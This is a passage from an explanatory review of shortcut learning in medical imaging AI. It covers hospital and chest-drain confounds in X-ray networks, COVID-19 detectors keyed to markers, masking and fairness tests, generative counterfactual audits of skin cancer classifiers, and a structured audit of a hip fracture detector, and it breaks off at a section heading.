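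They then tested whether networks learn to exploit such differences. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. With the rates reversed, the pooled score was 0.849 and the Indiana score was 0.683.

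The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Pooling data from real hospitals may also have helped, since the network trained on both had the highest score in Indiana. But anyone who saw only its score of 0.931 would have expected it to perform much better there than it did.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions on average.

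Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished ward patients from emergency patients without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The hospital also stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. This inversion is easy to see when comparing the two kinds of image, but the researchers found it only when they went through the images by hand.

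### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and then take more X-rays with the drain in place. Zech and colleagues warned that a network might learn to detect the tube. Such a network could do well at other hospitals, since they also use drains, but it might miss emergency department patients who had not been treated yet.

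A radiologist who looked through samples of ChestX-ray14 found that 80% of the images labelled as pneumothorax showed a chest drain (Oakden-Rayner, 2019, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*). In many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the drain had worked.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) then examined a network trained on the same collection. The radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He labelled each test image of a collapsed lung "drain" or "no drain", and the team scored the two groups separately. The overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The network therefore did worse on the patients who most needed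 a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

Wrong labels may explain some of that gap. In his earlier review, Oakden-Rayner could see a collapsed lung in only 60% of the images that had the label but no drain, a figure that probably rests on about ten images. Suppose the network scored 0.95 on the real cases in this group and ranked the mislabelled ones no better than chance. The group's score would then match the reported figure (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77), even though the network detected real cases well without a drain. The network probably ranked the mislabelled images somewhat above chance, in which case its score on the real cases would be below 0.95. Even so, the 0.17 difference is not a reliable measure of how much the network relied on drains.

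A fairer test needs better labels and a balanced set of patients. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses X-rays on which each collapsed lung has been outlined, and builds test sets with equal numbers of patients who have a collapsed lung and a drain, only a collapsed lung, only a drain, or neither. A network that only detects drains would score 0.5 on these sets.

Once someone has recognised the problem, sorting the images takes less expertise. The radiologist realised that chest drains mattered, but two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled them for *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022). The students learned what drains look like, labelled images independently and discussed their disagreements until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

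Clustering software can help to find such groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard program to sort the pneumothorax images by the network's internal measurements of them. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. On a collection of bone X-rays, however, the same program failed to separate patients with metal implants or worn joints, even though the network's accuracy differed greatly between those groups. A person still has to examine the clusters to work out what the images have in common.

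### COVID-19 detectors and the markers on the images

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so a network could score perfectly by recognising the source. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate these networks, called this worst-case confounding in an account by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021).

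In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, Alex DeGrave, Janizek and Su-In Lee built a dataset like those in the earlier papers. Its 408 positive images were X-rays that other researchers had collected from journal figures and websites, and its negative images came from ChestX-ray14. They trained networks on this dataset and tested them on images from Valencia, Spain.

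The networks performed very well on held-out images from the first dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. (If this means half of the AUROC above the chance level of 0.5, a score of 1 would fall to 0.75.) Networks trained on the Spanish images failed in the same way on the first dataset. This was surprising because the Spanish images all came from one region, but the negative images came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a later period.

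The team also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The team then counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it. This did not help either, which ruled out infected patients with normal-looking lungs as the cause.

Saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence a network's prediction, often highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted left-right markers, image corners and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not normally use to look for COVID-19.

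A saliency map shows where a network is looking, but not what it would take to change its answer. The team therefore trained a generative model, which produces new images, in four parts:

- One network altered negative images to make them look positive.
- A second network altered positive images to make them look negative.
- Two more networks tried to tell the altered images from real ones, which forced the first two to improve.

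A further rule required an image altered in one direction and then back to match the original, which discouraged needless changes. The generative model made the lungs hazier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. It also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably gave the altered images the new diagnosis.

These changes all occurred together, so the result did not show how much each one mattered. The researchers therefore tested the left-right markers separately by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size, repeated 1,000 times, had significantly smaller effects. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners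 of the image, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

These numbers come from individual images, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to a marker, but not how often a marker decided a diagnosis. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector can seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only across many. The team audited hundreds of models because chance differences in training can lead models to learn different shortcuts, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

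Some of the shortcuts worked in both datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as those in the training data. Half of the performance had disappeared and some of the rest probably came from such cues, so DeGrave, Janizek and Lee conclude that only a minority of the original performance reflected real signs of disease.

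DeGrave thought doctors rarely if ever used the detectors in patient care, because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one detector, COVID-Net, had been installed in several hospitals, but he did not know whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a detector on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists compiled, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, supplied the positive Spanish images in the University of Washington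 study. A collection with no obvious shortcut can therefore create one when researchers combine it with images from elsewhere.

### Hiding the organ

A simpler test is to black out the organ that a doctor would examine. If a network still makes accurate predictions, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that supplied the negative images in the COVID-19 study. They blacked out either the exact shape of the lungs or a whole rectangle containing them. They also made the opposite versions, with only the lungs or only the rectangle visible. They trained separate networks on the complete images and on each of the four altered versions.

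The networks scored between 0.85 and 0.93 for fluid around the lungs on test images masked in the same way as their training images. They scored 0.74 for pneumonia even with the whole rectangle missing. A logistic regression using only birth year, sex and X-ray beam direction scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using more than those three facts.

Networks trained on complete images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. This is weaker evidence of a defect than it seems, because the lung-only images also lacked the heart and some of the space where fluid collects, and the training data included no half-black images.

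The team asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. He found two of the 35 cases of disease in the images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. He also found many complete images hard to read without knowing the beam direction, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that the networks used cues a doctor would not recognise. Some cues had an obvious explanation, such as a pacemaker in a patient with an enlarged heart, but others were patches at the edge of the image with no apparent meaning.

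Sourget and colleagues tested the networks, which had been trained on Spanish X-rays, on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the United States. Those trained on images without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, so what they had learned from the Spanish images was nearly useless on the American ones. The networks trained on complete images scored only 0.56 to 0.72, so including the lungs in training did little to prevent poor performance on the American data.

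The team ran the same test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, using networks trained to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.68 with the whole photograph and 0.78 with only the disc. It was 0.58 with the disc hidden and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc missing as well, so by this test the networks had no shortcut.

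A second test cast doubt on that result. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the disc with the hollow at its centre, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. The researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in images from either the healthy patients or those with glaucoma. For the network trained on discs alone, the AUROC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, which showed that the network responded to size. Masking could not have revealed this, because the misleading cue was inside the region that a masking test counts as legitimate. A saliency map would have looked reassuring for the same reason.

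### Testing whether a shortcut causes unequal performance

Many networks work better for some groups of patients than for others, and a shortcut is only one possible cause. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check whether a shortcut is responsible. Its main example is a network that detects fluid around the lungs in ChestX-ray14 images and whose error rates vary with the patient's age.

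They first measured how much information about age the network's internal features contained by training a simple model to estimate age from them. Its estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network built to predict age.

They then trained the network on a second task, predicting age, and varied how strongly training rewarded or penalised it for carrying information about age. This produced 125 networks that ranged from very good to very poor at estimating age. If the networks with less information about age also perform more equally across age groups, the original network was probably using age as a shortcut.

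The researchers used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with a negative value indicating a shortcut. It was −0.22 for the original data, a weak but statistically significant result. They then removed patients until those with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than those without it, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. The AUROC also rose slightly, from 0.882 to 0.901, so anyone comparing the networks on an ordinary test would have chosen the one with the stronger shortcut. When the researchers instead removed patients to make the ages match, the correlation was no longer significant, and the AUROC, at 0.883, was no lower than with the original data.

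A network for diagnosing skin conditions missed acne more often in older people, but apparently not because it used age as a shortcut. Changing the amount of age information in the network had no significant effect on the inequality, even though the network carried a lot of it and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people, too few examples of older patients with acne or less reliable labels. If they are right, more photographs of these patients might fix the problem, whereas removing information about age would not.

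The two conclusions rest on similar correlations, however, of −0.18 for acne (p = 0.07) and −0.22 for fluid (p = 0.016). The acne result does not rule out a modest shortcut alongside the other causes. The test also requires developers to know which characteristic to investigate and to have it recorded for every patient.

A model that treats every demographic group alike can still score worse on one group if that group has more of the diseases that are hard to see. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by choosing the same mix of findings for every group before comparing them.

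### Large pre-trained models

Developers now often start with a large network that someone else has trained on many images, and add a small part for their own task. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If the embedding contains information about a shortcut, any model built on it can learn to use that shortcut.

In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) used 13 detection methods to look for traces of sex, age and race in seven networks' embeddings of 2,000 X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Some networks had learned from general photographs, and others, such as RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, from medical images. Six to eight of the methods found traces of sex in every network, and six or seven found traces of age and race.

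These counts exaggerate the agreement. Three of the methods always reported a shortcut, even on artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex, and three or four detected age and race. On a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, only two or three of the ten detected sex, and two detected age or race. Within each network, exactly the same methods detected age and race, which Cajas and colleagues take as a sign that yes-or-no thresholds hide real differences.

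Even a clear trace of the information would not show that a model uses it. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, networks that could estimate age about equally well differed greatly in fairness. Their error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when they were trained on balanced data, and by 47% when they were trained on biased data. The embedding study shows that medical pre-training does not remove information a model could use as a shortcut, but it does not show how often a finished model will rely on that information. It also did not test whether the embeddings reveal the hospital, which was the main problem in the pneumonia study.

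The images used for pre-training may affect how much a model relies on shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues cite an experiment by Juodelyte and others in which networks pre-trained on everyday photographs relied on shortcuts more than those pre-trained on radiology images, even though both scored about the same on ordinary tests.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* found a related weakness in vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. When both general and medical models were tested on chest X-rays, good average accuracy could hide failure on particular findings. Because the labels in ChestX-ray14 were too unreliable for a conclusive test, the paper repeated its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

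Pathology models, which read slides of tissue, face similar risks because laboratories differ in how they prepare and scan slides. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models relied on information about a slide's origin. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that failures in particular groups often show up only when someone breaks down the results by treatment, specimen type or scanner. This is possible only if the laboratory recorded those details for each slide.

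More training data does not reliably fix these problems, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. The paper describes a free program that checks large collections of X-rays and flags images for a person to examine. A program like this could have flagged Mount Sinai's inverted emergency images for review before training began.

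## Skin cancer classifiers examined by dermatologists with altered images

Most tests of X-ray models checked for a cue that someone already suspected, such as a chest drain. Research on skin cancer classifiers also began with suspected cues. These programs estimate from a photograph how likely a mole or other skin lesion is to be cancer, often melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer.

Narla and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2018 that a classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. Kelly and colleagues explain that lesions photographed with a ruler were more often cancerous, presumably because doctors measure the ones that worry them.

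Surgical ink caused a similar problem. Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed the same lesions with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin, and ran both versions through a classifier with European approval. The ink raised the melanoma scores and produced more false alarms. Comparing images of the same lesion is a strong test, but reviewers have to suspect that ink matters before they can test for it.

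Alex DeGrave, who had helped expose the shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors, tried to find such cues without guessing them in advance. He and four colleagues at the University of Washington and Stanford used software to alter photographs until a classifier's prediction flipped, then asked dermatologists what had changed. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023) reports the audit, and DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes it in detail.

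### Five classifiers, two kinds of image

The team examined these classifiers:

- DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known 2017 classifier whose developers had compared it to a dermatologist.
- ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier. A later version has European approval, but its developers would not release it.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps for the public.
- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller remake of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition on Kaggle.

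The researchers extracted the two networks from the apps' Android installation files. The developers of several other prominent classifiers declined to share theirs. The researchers needed the networks themselves because their method calculates how small changes to the pixels affect the output, so a hospital that sees only a vendor's scores could not run the same audit.

Some of the classifiers were built for ordinary photographs and others for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The team tested all five on both kinds of image. The 20,260 dermoscopic images came from ISIC, a public archive, and mostly showed light skin. The 889 ordinary photographs came from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection with more varied skin tones but less reliable diagnoses. Every image showed either a melanoma or a harmless lesion that can look like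 one.

A third set, of 282 biopsied lesions from Stanford, served only to measure accuracy. The classifiers could not have been trained on these images, and none performed satisfactorily on them.

### Drawing the same lesion twice

For each classifier and each kind of image, the team trained a generator, a network that redraws a photograph so that the classifier gives it a requested score. The generator learns by reducing a total penalty with three parts:

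L = L(realism) + 3 × L(similarity) + L(score)

The first two penalties work like the rules in the COVID-19 study. A second network, the realism network, is trained to detect redrawn images, and the generator must be able to turn each redrawn image back into the original. The score penalty ties the changes to the classifier by being high when the classifier's score for the redrawn image is far from the requested score.

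The team then requested two versions of each lesion, one with a score of about 0.05 (benign) and one with a score of about 0.95 (malignant). These altered pictures are called counterfactual images because they show how the photograph would have to differ to get another prediction. In one example, Scanoma scored the original photograph 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The versions differed in the lesion's colour and in the number of brown spots on the surrounding skin.

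DeGrave's team chose the weight of 3 by eye. The original technique, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, came with a suggested weight of 100, and the team lowered it until people could see the changes.

The team also fixed a more serious fault. In the original technique, the realism network compared each redrawn image with real images that had received similar scores. The generator could therefore add anything common in high-scoring images, even if it had no effect on the classifier's score. To show this, the researchers trained a classifier on ordinary images without red dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The original technique changed the dot anyway, which would have led an investigator to conclude wrongly that the classifier relied on it. The team's version compares redrawn images with real images of every score, and it did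 not change the dot.

This is only one test with one artificial cue, but it matters for the whole audit because, without the correction, a dermatologist could accurately describe a difference between two pictures even though that difference had no influence on the classifier.

### What the dermatologists recorded

Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, first removed images with visible flaws. The team also dropped pairs in which both images fell on the same side of the classifier's cut-off. To compare the classifiers fairly, it kept only lesions for which all five generators had produced a usable pair. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

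For each pair, the dermatologists said which picture looked more like melanoma and what differed between the two. They did not know which version was meant to be malignant or which classifier the pair came from. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words, for example "skin lines more prominent", and said which picture had more of the feature. The team grouped these remarks into a list of standard terms. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or add something new.

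The team then counted how often the readers had noted each feature. Suppose both readers look at 100 pairs from one classifier. If one notes pinker skin in the malignant version of 50 pairs and the other in 30, the score is 80 out of 200, or 40%. If this is more than twice the score for pinker skin in the benign version, the team counts pinkness as pushing that classifier towards "malignant". If neither direction has twice the score of the other, the team records the direction as mixed.

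The dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an effect but often noted it at different rates, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how much a feature matters. A subtle change that dermatologists rarely notice could still change the classifier's score substantially.

### Sound, doubtful and unexpected cues

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
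| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant for some classifiers, especially SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Possible sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs | May indicate the part of the body |
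| Pinker surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Probably lighting or colour balance |

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image. ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs, which may explain its reversal on dermoscopic images.

The dermatologists and the classifiers generally agreed about which image in a pair looked more malignant, again except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with dermatologists is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

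Some mistakes were ones a doctor might make. Scanoma called a harmless lesion malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment pattern, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it too. ModelDerm made a stranger mistake when it missed a melanoma. It scored the image as malignant after the generator lightened the lesion, thinned the hair on the surrounding skin and added redness. A dermatologist would not normally find a lighter lesion more suspicious.

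In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the dermatologists, suggests that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin, which could lead a classifier to treat hair as a cue for melanoma. The team did not check this guess against any classifier's training images.

### A separate test of colour

The generator usually changes several features at once, so the pairs cannot show how much each change matters. Colour was one feature the researchers could alter by itself, so they shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount and recalculated the scores.

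The results matched the dermatologists' remarks. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma. DeepDerm's scores changed the most, falling by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. That could move a borderline lesion across the cut-off. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave says that pinkness could come from lighting or a camera's colour balance. Someone using a phone app could therefore get a different result in another room.

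The same approach did not settle the most worrying finding. In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was darker surrounding skin, which consistently appeared in the malignant versions. In some pairs, the generator had darkened only an area in shadow or the edge of the lesion, which made the lesion look larger. In others, it had darkened all the skin.

In the preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues reported that their method had uncovered a bias related to skin tone, although they acknowledged that lighting could also be responsible. The later version is more cautious. The team had tried three ways of changing the brightness of the photographs, and the results varied considerably depending on which one they used. The audit gives a good reason to test these classifiers on people with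 different skin tones under controlled lighting, but it does not establish that skin tone itself changes the scores.

### Cues the audit could miss

The audit identified pinkness and hair without anyone having to list them beforehand, whereas the ink study could only test the effect of ink. Saliency maps also need no list, but the three kinds the team tried showed little more than that a classifier might be using the lesion.

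The audit still depends on what the generator can render. DeGrave says that similar generators have difficulty making large changes of shape, so this one may rarely alter the size of a lesion. The audit is also unlikely to reveal the effect of features that are rare in the images, such as stitches. Screening may have removed other cues. Only 92 of the 889 ordinary photographs reached the final analysis, and cues that the generator rendered badly would tend to be removed along with the rejected pictures.

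The final lists of features do not name rulers or ink, although they include general entries for artefacts. The classifiers may not have relied on rulers or ink in these images, or the generators may have been unable to draw them convincingly. Their absence from the lists therefore does not prove that a classifier ignores them.

The method is also limited because a network may respond to a texture that dermatologists cannot see or have no word for. For example, neural networks can estimate a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which eye doctors find difficult. Two dermatologists with other training might have noticed different things or grouped their remarks differently.

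Later work on a related problem suggests that the features an audit identifies can leave much of a model's performance unexplained. An abstract in Stanford's *All Publications* describes DREAM, a method for finding the signals behind AI predictions of demographic attributes. The signals it identified explained about 42% of performance in dermatology and about 15% in radiology. Those figures do not apply directly to melanoma classifiers, and DeGrave's audit gives no equivalent figure for the features it lists.

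### When an odd cue is a real sign

Reviewers should not remove every unfamiliar cue. Brown spots, for example, can be a sign of sun damage, and sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma. Earlier studies had suggested that classifiers were using sun-damaged skin around a lesion to recognise other conditions. According to DeGrave, a later study found that this clue also helped people diagnose actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by the sun), and that sun damage was more common around melanomas than around harmless moles.

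Training a classifier to ignore brown spots might therefore have made it worse. But sun damage cannot justify every use of the spots, because they shifted some classifiers' scores toward benign. If the spots are a real sign of melanoma, those scores moved in the wrong direction. The direction of an effect can thus help an expert judge a cue whose medical value is uncertain.

Developers could next compare real lesions with and without the cue, matched for diagnosis, body site and camera. If the classifier's errors depend on the cue, developers can retrain it and test whether it improves on new patients. DeGrave's team did not retrain the five classifiers, so their audit does not show whether fixing the problems they found would help.

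### Expert time and later methods

The two dermatologists each needed about 30 minutes for 20 pairs. At that rate, 960 pairs take each of them 24 hours, or 48 hours in total, which is just under 10 hours per classifier, not counting time spent screening images or grouping remarks. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. This is a modest amount of work for a company that sells a classifier to the public, but a hospital would struggle to repeat it for every product it considers.

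Fewer assessments may be enough for a narrower question. In a survey reported in *Mediffusion* (2024), seven medical professionals made 280 assessments of original and altered images, rating how visible the original condition still was in the altered version. This tests whether the images show the intended disease, but the experts did not have to work out what a classifier relies on.

Other methods try to separate changes that DeGrave's generator makes together. *DISSECT* (2021) produces several altered versions of an image to show different concepts that influence a prediction. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* describes a method from Google that changes each discovered feature independently. An interdisciplinary panel then considers whether the feature reflects known biology, social circumstances or something new. The method's developers applied it to eight prediction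 tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the inside and outside of the eye. A similar panel could help interpret features such as brown spots or hair, for which knowing what a dermatologist normally looks for is not enough.

Researchers are also using altered images to teach. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* includes a task in which medical students and doctors see a real X-ray beside an altered one from the same patient and try to tell them apart. In the dermatology audit, the generator redrew both pictures in each pair, so a flaw it added to every image would not help tell the benign version from the malignant one.

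## A hip fracture detector put through a structured audit

The dermatologists in the skin cancer audit described what changed a classifier's score, but nobody worked out which cues could lead to patient harm, or how severe it could be. A structured audit starts from the possible harm. Reviewers list the ways a model could fail in a particular clinic, rank them, and test for the worst. One team has published such an audit of a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. An earlier study had already given good reason to distrust such models.

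### Predicting fractures from the scanner and the paperwork

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority.

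The models predicted all 19 facts from the image better than chance, with an AUROC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for priority. They predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.78, while a model that used only the hospital facts scored 0.89.

Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the image model was detecting fractures at all by changing the test patients without changing the model. They kept the 207 test X-rays with fractures and paired each one with the most similar fracture-free X-ray not already used. A model that detects fractures should still rank the fractured hip above its match.

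| How they chose the fracture-free X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem, and Badgeley and colleagues note that most deep-learning studies do not do even that.

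The model was weak. Badgeley and colleagues had shrunk the X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels, which may erase a thin fracture line, and the training set included only 572 images with fractures. So the experiment shows that a model can score 0.78 with little or no ability to detect a fracture, but not that every hip fracture model works this way. They ran the same test on a stronger network from the University of Adelaide, which first crops the image to the hip joint and keeps much more detail. It scored 0.99 with both random and matched controls.

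However, the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on. According to the later audit paper, the exact scanner models were not available, so the matching could hardly have accounted for scanner model, the cue that was easiest to detect in New York.

A model that relies on such cues can also mislead a doctor who already knows about them. Suppose a recent fall triples a patient's odds of a fracture from 1:9 to 1:3, a risk of 25%. If the model's output also triples the odds because the image contains traces of how the hospital handles people who fall, a doctor who uses both will count the fall twice and arrive at 50%. In a simulation by Badgeley and colleagues, this double counting reduced performance only slightly. Combining the image model with patient facts as if they were independent gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on everything together.

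### The steps of the audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted a general framework for auditing AI inside organisations. It includes failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. A failure mode is a condition under which a system tends to go wrong repeatedly, as opposed to a single error. The audit has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors write down the intended use and the intended effect on care. They also name any outcome so bad that it must never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.
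2. Mapping: they trace the patient's route through the clinic and the data's route through the software, and note what could fail at each point.
3. Collecting materials: they gather test data, earlier evaluations, a description of the training data and, if possible, the model.
4. Testing: they review the model's errors, score it separately on subgroups, and try inputs designed to make it fail.
5. Reflection: they decide what to change, whether the hospital should go on using the model, and when to audit it again.

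The hip detector was meant to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone in emergency patients, so that staff could admit them under the orthopaedic team and book more scans if necessary. The hope was for quicker surgery and fewer unnecessary scans.

The auditors rank the failures from the mapping stage by a "risk priority number", which combines severity, frequency and the chance that someone will notice in time. In the hip audit, they scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They left out the detection score because staff could not easily detect most of the failures, so the scores would have been much the same.

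Liu and colleagues warn that the number only ranks risks and does not measure safety. Even the ranking can be debatable. If auditors multiply the scores, as engineers usually do, a harmless error that happens several times a day scores 1 × 4 = 4, the same as a fatal error that happens every six months. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that such analyses can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

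At the testing stage, auditors take some subgroups from the usual table of patient characteristics, such as age and sex. Clinicians define others from their knowledge of the disease, and often have to label the images by hand, as with the chest drains described earlier. The error review may suggest more. Auditors can run most of these tests by submitting new cases and looking at the output, whereas the skin cancer audit required access to the networks themselves.

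The possible remedies depend on who is auditing. A developer can retrain the model, adjust its threshold or change the instructions for use. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the model for certain patients, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level, with the hospital switching the model off at once if it falls below that level.

They want developers and users to do the audit together, with help from clinical experts. Liu says in the University of Birmingham's *AI in health* that this works best when clinicians and manufacturers collaborate. The paper leaves open who should lead, since few people have both clinical and computing skills. The radiologists' professional college in Australia and New Zealand has recommended that each imaging department appoint a suitably trained radiologist to do regular audits.

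### The detector against radiologists, and at Stanford

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested the Adelaide network that Badgeley and colleagues had examined. Its developers had trained it on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 4,861 of them with fractures. They left out hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the hospital's images, so the detector cannot be used on those patients.

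Five radiologists and the detector read 400 images from emergency patients, half of them with fractures. The detector's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. At the chosen threshold of 0.62, the detector missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, which gave it a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. No doctor in the study had a higher sensitivity or a higher specificity.

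The size of this lead depends on how one scores uncertain answers. Radiologists could say that a fracture was likely but that further imaging was needed, and the main analysis did not count that as finding the fracture. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted uncertain answers as positive, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985 (95% confidence interval 0.958 to 1.000), so the remaining difference could easily be chance. The stricter scoring is defensible because further imaging causes the delay that the detector is supposed to prevent.

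The team then tested the detector on 81 images from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures. The AUROC was still 0.980, but at the same threshold sensitivity fell to 75%, so the detector missed 10 of the 40 fractures. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%, but even 87% is well below the Adelaide figure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged the detector clinically unusable at Stanford with that threshold.

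The detector gave many Stanford fractures lower scores than it would have given in Adelaide, but it still ranked most of them above the healthy hips, so the AUROC hardly changed. To raise the sensitivity above 95%, the team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. At that threshold, five of the 41 healthy hips were false alarms. The team chose it after seeing the results, so it would need to be checked on new patients.

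Nobody has established why the scores fell. In a thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) writes "we do not have a reasonable explanation". Differences in equipment are an obvious possible cause, but the team had no scanner data from Adelaide to test this.

### Ten errors

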